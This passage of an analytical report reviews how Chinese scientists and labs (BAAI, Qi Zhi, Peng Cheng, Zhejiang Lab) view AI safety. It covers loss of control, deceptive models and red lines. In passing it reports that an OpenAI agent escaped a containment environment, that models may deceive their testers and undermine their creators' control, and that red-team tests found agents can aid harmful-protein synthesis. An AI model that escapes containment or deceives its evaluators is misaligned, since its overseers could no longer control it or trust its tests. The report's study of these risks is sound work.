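Huang has been writing about superhuman machines since 2015, when he published an article on a possible "superbrain". According to Logogram, he saw no fundamental barrier to building one by imitating the human brain in hardware or software. He expected machines to benefit from growing data and better components, work without rest, cooperate at any scale, and improve themselves repeatedly. He predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them, which was a good guess for mathematics and programming but less so for physical tasks.

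In the article, Huang thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity might merge into its further evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

He co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021. In 2023 he signed the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. His signature is some of the best evidence that his concern is real, because the Chinese government had no framework on loss of control at the time and has never asked for a pause.

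By mid-2025, Huang's emphasis had changed. When an interviewer asked whether advancing AI and making it safe conflicted, he answered that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He also claimed that GPT-5 had not come out yet because of the 2023 letter. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime, including its first reasoning model.

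A pause is compatible with stronger safeguards if developers use it to build them, but Huang didn't make that argument. He had elsewhere called for people to invest as much in dealing with risks as they put into their passion for development, and doubted that they would. If they don't, AI capabilities will keep growing while safeguards stay weak, which the 2023 letter was meant to prevent.

His timetable makes the problem more pressing. He first presented it at BAAI's 2024 conference and repeated it in a closing speech in June 2026, summarised in 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026).

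| Level | Stage of AI | Date | Danger or consequence, according to Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinks less well than people | Past | People misuse it |
| 1 | Thinks better than people | Now | People must choose between "lying flat" (giving up) and rational trust |
| 2 | Has superhuman physical abilities | About 2035 | People can no longer physically control it |
| 3 | Becomes conscious by combining perception and thought | None given | "Rise of the machines" |
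| 4 | Becomes aware of itself | None given | Humans may become an inferior species |
| 5 | Leaves human knowledge and brain design behind | None given | It may explore the universe alone |

According to Logogram, Huang has consistently predicted AGI around 2045. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do and be able to do anything they can, but far faster. This definition is stricter than the usual one, which covers only intellectual tasks. By his dates, people would lose physical control of AI about ten years before it becomes AGI in his sense.

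Huang Tiejun answered reporters' questions for more than 70 minutes the day after the June 2026 conference opened. 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) reported that he considered self-improving AI "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), yet opposed exaggerating the danger. He said that AI isn't conscious in the narrow human sense but already behaves in ways that resemble consciousness. He thought AI and people might coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and people need food.

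His answer about robots was much more confident. He said developers would never let machines act as they pleased, and could monitor everything a robot perceives and intends. Because a robot's behaviour runs on chips and software, he said, it would not develop deep intentions such as attacking someone, and people could step in at every stage. But at the conference he also described AI as something of a black box, and said people can neither control it nor guarantee that it will only benefit them, according to *智源黄铁军* (2026) in 经济观察报 (the Economic Observer).

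These statements don't fit together well. The difference over control could be explained by saying that today's robots are controllable and future self-improving systems are not. But this doesn't explain the difference over transparency, because advanced robots also run on neural networks. Engineers can record what a robot's cameras see and what commands reach its motors without knowing why the network chose those commands. Only a month later, the OpenAI agent, which also ran on chips and software, escaped an environment built to contain it.

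The argument about food and electricity is also weak, because power stations and data centres need land, water and fuel, which people need too. The Chinese government's safety framework does not rule out competition for these resources.

At the conference, Huang's favourite comparison was of humans and AI to parents and a child who quarrel but can't be separated. Wang Jian, the head of Zhejiang Lab, who was on stage with him, only partly agreed. He warned against human arrogance and said that people had once feared fire as well. The comparison fits Huang's position in part, since parents don't control their grown children and can only hope to have raised them well. But human children inherit their parents' nature, and a careful upbringing may not be enough for a different kind of creature, like Zhou's tiger cub.

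Huang probably never expected people to stay in charge for good. In 2015 he hoped that humanity would merge with something greater, and he has since called AGI the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation, saying it would go into space while people looked after the Earth. If he sees losing control as a likely and possibly good stage of history, that would explain why he forecasts it calmly and dislikes alarm. It is less clear what his shields would then be for, beyond protecting people from misuse in the meantime. His view also fits poorly with Xi's call for AI to stay under human control.

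### Wang Zhongyuan: the danger in the physical world

Wang used to think that AGI was 40 or 50 years away. Because of ChatGPT, he came to think in 2023 that it might take only four or five, and in November 2026 he told 贝壳财经 that some form of it might already exist. He said that recent models' abilities in programming, mathematics and science are AGI abilities, but mostly in the digital world, and that AGI in the physical world still has a long way to go.

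So Wang is willing to apply the term to software that reasons at a high level, while Huang reserves it for a system that can also perceive and act. They also differ a little on robots. Huang told reporters in June that robots might match people at everyday physical work within two or three years, although he expected a full model of the world to take much longer.

Wang illustrated the difficulty with the example of drinks on a table. A person carries an open cup of coffee carefully because a spill would ruin the carpet, and worries less about a bottle with its cap on. People practise predicting such consequences from infancy, and he said no robot can yet predict them the way people do. A robot must also learn new tasks at a reasonable cost, and a factory can't accept a production line that stops whenever the connection to a distant data centre falters.

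Wang Zhongyuan sees the world model as the bridge to physical AGI, and compares it to a language model that predicts physical states instead of words. He told 钛媒体 in *智源王仲远：世界模型是通往物理AGI之桥* (2026) that video generators are not world models. They learn partly from films and science fiction, so objects in their videos may vanish or defy gravity. BAAI's model, Physis, combines video with depth measurements, 3D scans, and touch and force readings.

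Wang also treats work on world models as safety work, because a robot that predicts badly will behave unpredictably in a factory or a home. His reasoning holds for accidents, but a better world model also makes a robot more capable, so if its goals are wrong, it will pursue them more effectively. World models alone don't address the kind of risk that worries Zhang, where a capable system does damage while carrying out a harmless task.

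He considers physical harm the more difficult problem because it may be impossible to undo, while harm in the digital world can sometimes be repaired. He gave the example of a robot that brings an old person a cup of water, which may be scalding or spill.

Nobody can recall a leaked medical record or an open-weight model, and the scientists in London warned of cyberattacks that shut down hospitals and water supplies. Software can also repeat a mistake on thousands of machines at once, whereas a clumsy robot usually hurts the people near it. Wang is right that robots need their own safety tests, but he has not shown that they are the greater danger. Most of the red lines he signed in 2024 concern things an AI could do without a body.

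### Does the Academy do enough safety research?

Logogram argues that BAAI's use of resources does not reflect Huang's call for stronger defences, and that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research. The academy's 2026 conference gives some evidence for and against these criticisms.

On 12 June Wang presented a "brain" for robots, three large models and four AI agents, as 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026) reported. One of the eight, an agent for detecting risks from harmful proteins, was about safety. Researchers at the academy had acted as attackers and found that AI agents can help someone search for, obtain and synthesise harmful proteins. They promised to publish a test report soon.

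This is serious work on one of the red lines, and it was timely because Shanghai AI Laboratory had left biological and chemical risks out of the tests it published that February. BAAI also has particular reason to study these risks because another of its models, OpenComplex, predicts how drugs bind to their targets. But the value of the finding depends on the report, because outsiders need to know which agents the researchers tested, how much help the agents gave beyond an ordinary internet search, and whether the safeguards on existing models would have stopped them.

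One in eight of the academy's products concerns safety, well below the third of research spending that all three leaders called for in 2024. Counting products is a crude measure, and safety's share of the budget is probably even smaller, because a large model costs far more than a test. The academy's limited resources may explain why its safety programme is small in absolute terms, but they don't explain why safety's share is small.

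Safety was more prominent in the conference talks. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, devoted his opening talk to it. He argued that controlling AI through feedback works poorly, and that developers should first specify exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that it does so. He hoped AI would help write the proofs, and predicted that machine intelligence would run the world by 2050. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, warned that a badly designed reward can lead a system to satisfy its instructions in a perverse way.

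Wang chaired a discussion of self-improving AI, with speakers from Xiaomi, Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University, according to 华夏时报's *AI制造AI？* (2026). The remarks 智东西 reported from it were about training methods, costs and the success of coding models. Huang's warning that self-improvement is uncontrollable came the next day. 环球网's account of the conference highlighted forums on agents, robots, neuroscience and education, but none on safety. The programme covered more than twenty topics, so 环球网 could have left out a smaller safety session, but safety was not a main theme.

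The charge therefore fairly describes the academy's priorities, though the protein tests make it less true than it was in 2025. The test data and standards for physical AI that Wang promised for December 2026 would add to BAAI's record in the area it knows best. They would be especially useful if they covered robots that pursue the wrong goal as well as accidents such as spilled water.

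## Andrew Yao, Gao Wen and the head of Zhejiang Lab

Andrew Yao, the founder and president of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, pointed out in 2025 that AI safety has no proofs of what a program will do. Whitfield Diffie told BAAI's conference the next year that developers should have such proofs before relying on a program. Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, where proof is the normal standard. He has signed all five IDAIS statements. Gao Wen, who runs Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Wang Jian, who runs Zhejiang Lab, have played a much smaller part in the international debate on AI risk. Both of their laboratories are built around large computing projects.

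### A sorting program and a trained network

According to Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao said in an interview at WAIC in July 2025 that AGI was arriving faster than expected. He added that safety matters all the more because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design.

A basic sorting program takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The first number is in order by itself. If the first ten are in order, putting the eleventh in its place leaves eleven in order, and the same step works at every length. So the program sorts every list correctly, including lists nobody has tried. A proof can also establish the most work the program will need, which for ten numbers is 45 comparisons.

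Developers don't write a trained network's rules in this way. They choose a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well on examples. Understanding the procedure doesn't tell them what the model will do with an unfamiliar input, so they have to test it. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a model passes all of 3,000 random tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar cases. At a million questions a day, that still allows up to a thousand daily failures. The estimate also applies only to questions that resemble the tests, and an attacker will deliberately choose different ones.

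"Safe", unlike "sorted", has no exact definition, so even with a perfect method of proof, someone would still have to write down what to prove.

Yao slightly overstates the contrast with ordinary software, because engineers test most of it without proving it correct either. But the lack of proof matters more for a large neural network, because engineers mostly can't find and repair a fault in it the way they usually can by reading ordinary code.

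### Deception and loss of control

Testing is even weaker if a model can mislead its testers. Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and he called for attention to "existential risks". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes both remarks from the South China Morning Post. MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collected them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its memo is a poor guide to how often Yao says such things.

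The statements Yao has signed are a better guide to his views. He helped convene the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023, whose participants saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They believed AI might pose an existential risk, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Chinese government published its first safety framework almost a year later, so Yao wasn't repeating it.

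In May 2024 Yao was a lead author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in the journal *Science*. It describes companies turning to general-purpose systems that can act and pursue goals by themselves, and warns of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an "irreversible loss of human control". A society can learn from a fraud or a cyberattack and do better next time, but it would have no such chance after an irreversible loss of control. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was a co-author, as were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Tsinghua's school of public policy published a Chinese translation of the whole paper, which makes it hard to dismiss as a message for foreigners.

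Yao was more guarded in the WAIC interview. Jin reports that he attributed the fear of uncontrollable AI to "several experts" and said that people everywhere can live better if safety governance is done well. He also recommended Shanghai as a world centre for such governance, which is unsurprising because his institute depends on the city's goodwill.

### The Shanghai statement

Yao's institute had just co-hosted the fourth IDAIS meeting, on AI deception, with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Safe AI Forum in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. The scientists wrote that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's WAIC notes that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such risks in the future.

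According to IDAIS, the signatories asked for three things:

- Developers should have to provide assurance that advanced models are safe, through rigorous evaluation, attacks by testers, and monitoring before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines that inspectors can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop AI that is safe by design, so that safety isn't something developers add afterwards.

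The second request depends heavily on the third. A red line is something a system must never do. A mathematician can prove that a sorting program will never cross such a line, but inspectors of a trained network can only report that it didn't cross the line during their tests, and a deceptive model might pass those tests too. Inspectors could still check how much computing power a developer used and whether it ran the agreed tests, so the idea has some use even without a theory, though more as a check on the developer than on the model.

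IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two researchers from Zhou Bowen's laboratory as signatories, but not Zhou himself, who attended the meeting. He may have been wary of signing as a serving director. Official ties alone can't explain the omission, though, because Wei Kai of the state think tank CAICT signed.

The scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Yao also joined Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Microsoft's Craig Mundie at a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to the official account, the guests said that AI brings challenges as well as opportunities, but the account does not specify the challenges.

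Yao also has a semi-official role as one of the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), according to MIRI, which cites a study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025). The association presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI, an official of the state planning commission said at WAIC in 2025 that the association's member institutions had set it up with government support. The position gives Yao a way to reach policymakers that few academics have, and probably a reason to speak carefully.

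### A ban on superintelligence

Yao nevertheless signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, names him as a signatory in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists him, alongside Ya-Qin Zhang.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than AGI, so someone can support the ban and still welcome AGI. The signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

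This goes well beyond what Beijing asks for, which is human control but not a halt, so it is the best single piece of evidence that Yao's concern is his own. Yao, a 78-year-old founder with a Turing Award, also risks less by signing than a mid-career director would.

How long such a ban would last depends on what evidence of safety scientists would accept. If they insisted on the kind of guarantee that Yao finds missing, the ban might never end, because nobody knows whether a useful proof of safety is possible for such a system. If they accepted extensive testing, as aviation regulators do, it could end much sooner, but a deceptive system would defeat the tests. The statement doesn't specify the standard, so Yao's signature doesn't show which one he prefers.

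### Yao in 2026

In March 2026 Yao and colleagues at Tsinghua discussed AI safety with a delegation from the Safe AI Forum. He signed the London statement in April, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports.

The London signatories were worried about biological threats as well as cyberattacks. They wrote that leading AI systems now outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, according to the text published by 清华大学智能产业研究院. They wanted legally binding rules requiring companies that make genetic material to screen their orders. For open-weight models, they asked developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data, though they admitted that this would not be a lasting solution by itself. They also proposed graded oversight of AI systems, modelled on laboratory biosafety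 levels.

None of this requires a theory of neural networks, which may be part of its appeal. Screening a DNA order works the same way whether or not anyone understands the model that designed the sequence. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, had become one item in a list of later dangers. The signatories had found something more urgent, but they probably still worried about loss of control, since they called the trouble with cyberattacks a warning of what losing control might bring.

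Yao sounded different at WAIC on 18 July 2026, where he spoke with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography. The warning in the headline of 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek)'s report, *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Famous academician sounds a warning"), was about failing to adapt. Yao said that AI in five years would be nothing like today's, and that using it in almost any field could produce surprising results. Researchers would not have an easy time for long, because AI would keep raising the standard for publishable work. He thought the key question was how people could form better teams with AI. He said even MIT and Tsinghua would stay at the forefront only if their teachers and students adapted quickly.

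A scientist can consistently want AI as a colleague and oppose building one that surpasses everybody. But the first kind of AI is closer to the second than it appears, because a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and judges the results could also work on improving AI. The faster universities and companies adapt in the way Yao recommends, the more urgent it becomes to define which systems should be prohibited.

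The Qi Zhi Institute's researchers share at least some of Yao's concern. Xu Wei and He Tianxing, who both lead research groups there, signed the Shanghai statement, and He had also signed the one in Venice. Both also hold posts at Tsinghua, as Yao does, so it is hard to separate the institute's safety work from the university's. The signatures and a jointly hosted meeting are evidence of interest in the problem but don't show whether anyone has made progress on it.

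### Gao Wen and the 2021 paper

Gao's main contribution to the subject is an early Chinese paper on the risks of AGI, which predates most of Yao's contributions. He is the last of its seven authors, directly after Huang Tiejun. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces those risks to three sources. People can't interpret the models, so they don't know why a system decides as it does. Algorithms and hardware are unreliable, so a system may fail even when its aims are good. And people may be unable to control a machine that has developed an autonomous consciousness.

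Logogram finds that these sources roughly match an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance (checking a system), robustness (making it dependable) and specification (giving it the right aims). The resemblance reflects Western influence, as the reference list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by a group of Western researchers, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Liu and colleagues propose judging how dangerous an AGI is by its abilities, motives and behaviour. Their countermeasures are to understand AI systems better, align and control them, and standardise how developers build and train them. The paper's abstract in the engineering journal 中国工程科学 groups the measures by stage. During research, scientists should check the theoretical foundations, make models interpretable, strictly limit the AGI's basic values and promote technical standards. Once AGI is in use,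 people should prevent man-made problems, select the system's motives and give it human values.

The details are much less convincing. Logogram shows that Liu and colleagues use "consciousness" for at least two things. In one passage it is something for researchers to develop, apparently the mental structure that lets people learn a new skill from few examples. Elsewhere it is the quality that leads a machine to evade human control. A reader who took both passages literally would try to build something the paper lists as a source of danger. The Chinese title may have contributed to the confusion by using 强人工智能, literally "strong AI", a term philosophers often use for a machine that really has a mind.

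Liu and colleagues contradict themselves more openly on how to give AGI human values. They first call evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route". These algorithms generate many candidate rules, keep those that score best, vary them and repeat. But scoring the rules would require a reliable way to recognise human values, and finding one is most of the problem. In the next paragraph, they say that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult, and that the only way is to emulate a whole brain in a computer. Even a perfect copy of a brain might not be safe, because it would copy greed and dishonesty too.

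It is hard to tell how much of this is Gao's own thinking. *Technical Countermeasures* cites four works by Huang, including his 2015 article on the "superbrain", and none by Gao. The fondness for copying the brain is very much Huang's. The paper gives its address as Peking University, not Peng Cheng Laboratory. Gao may have contributed little to the argument, but he put his name to it three years before the government published its framework.

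A Chinese Academy of Engineering project paid for the paper, which is about keeping AI under control. The project's title combined AI anquan with "independent and controllable" (自主可控), a phrase that in Chinese policy means that China, rather than foreigners, controls the technology it depends on.

### Computing power and open models

Peng Cheng Laboratory mainly serves the first of these aims with its Huawei chips and models. Domestic chips protect Chinese researchers against American export controls, which is anquan in the sense of security, but they do nothing to make a model honest.

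Large public computers could still help prevent loss of control. A state-backed laboratory that owns the machines can see who uses them and for how long, so it would be one of the easiest places to enforce the register of large training runs that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Beijing. It could also lend computing time to researchers who can't afford to test large models.

Outsiders can examine the inner workings of an open model, which helps with the first of the three risks in the 2021 paper, but they can also retrain it for harmful purposes, as Zhang Hongjiang warned. A laboratory that took the paper seriously would test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it.

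The paper is weak evidence of what Gao thinks now, because it came out before ChatGPT and long before an AI agent broke out of a test environment. Huang's position has shifted a good deal since the paper came out, and Gao's may have too.

### Wang Jian and the comparison with fire

Little is known about Wang Jian's views on AI safety. His clearest comment came at BAAI's June 2026 conference, when he spoke about human arrogance and the old fear of fire in reply to Huang.

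The comparison to fire is only partly reassuring. Many cities burned before people learned to live with fire, and fire doesn't plan or hide what it is doing. In the remark about arrogance, Wang may have meant that people are arrogant to think they can control AI, or to think human intelligence is so special that a rival must be a catastrophe. The reference to fire makes the second reading more likely, but neither is a position on AGI.

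His other appearances in 2026 were about infrastructure such as the laboratory's computing satellites. The satellites raise a modest safety question because technicians can't reach them to disconnect the power. Operators need a remote shutdown that works even when the onboard software malfunctions. Space engineers have long experience with this kind of reliability problem, which is very different from the deception that worries Yao.

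### Theorists and builders

Yao is the only one of the three who speaks of existential risk in his own name. Gao has signed a paper that covers both unreliable and uncontrollable machines, while Wang Jian talks about computing capacity. IDAIS lists neither Gao nor Wang among the signatories of its first four statements. Their absence proves little about their views, because the organisers choose whom to invite.

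The laboratories' missions probably explain part of the difference. Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab have to deliver supercomputers and satellites, and their directors need long-term public money for these projects, so they have good reason to talk about what the projects will achieve. Yao's institute produces ideas, and AI safety is attractive to a theorist because it still lacks a theory.

But Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds large models with public money, and it does more visible safety work than any of the others. Personal history seems to matter at least as much. Yao has worked with Bengio and Russell on AI safety since 2023, as often under Tsinghua's name as under his institute's. Gao came to the subject in 2021 through a project of the Academy of Engineering and a group of colleagues at Peking University, not through the laboratory he runs.
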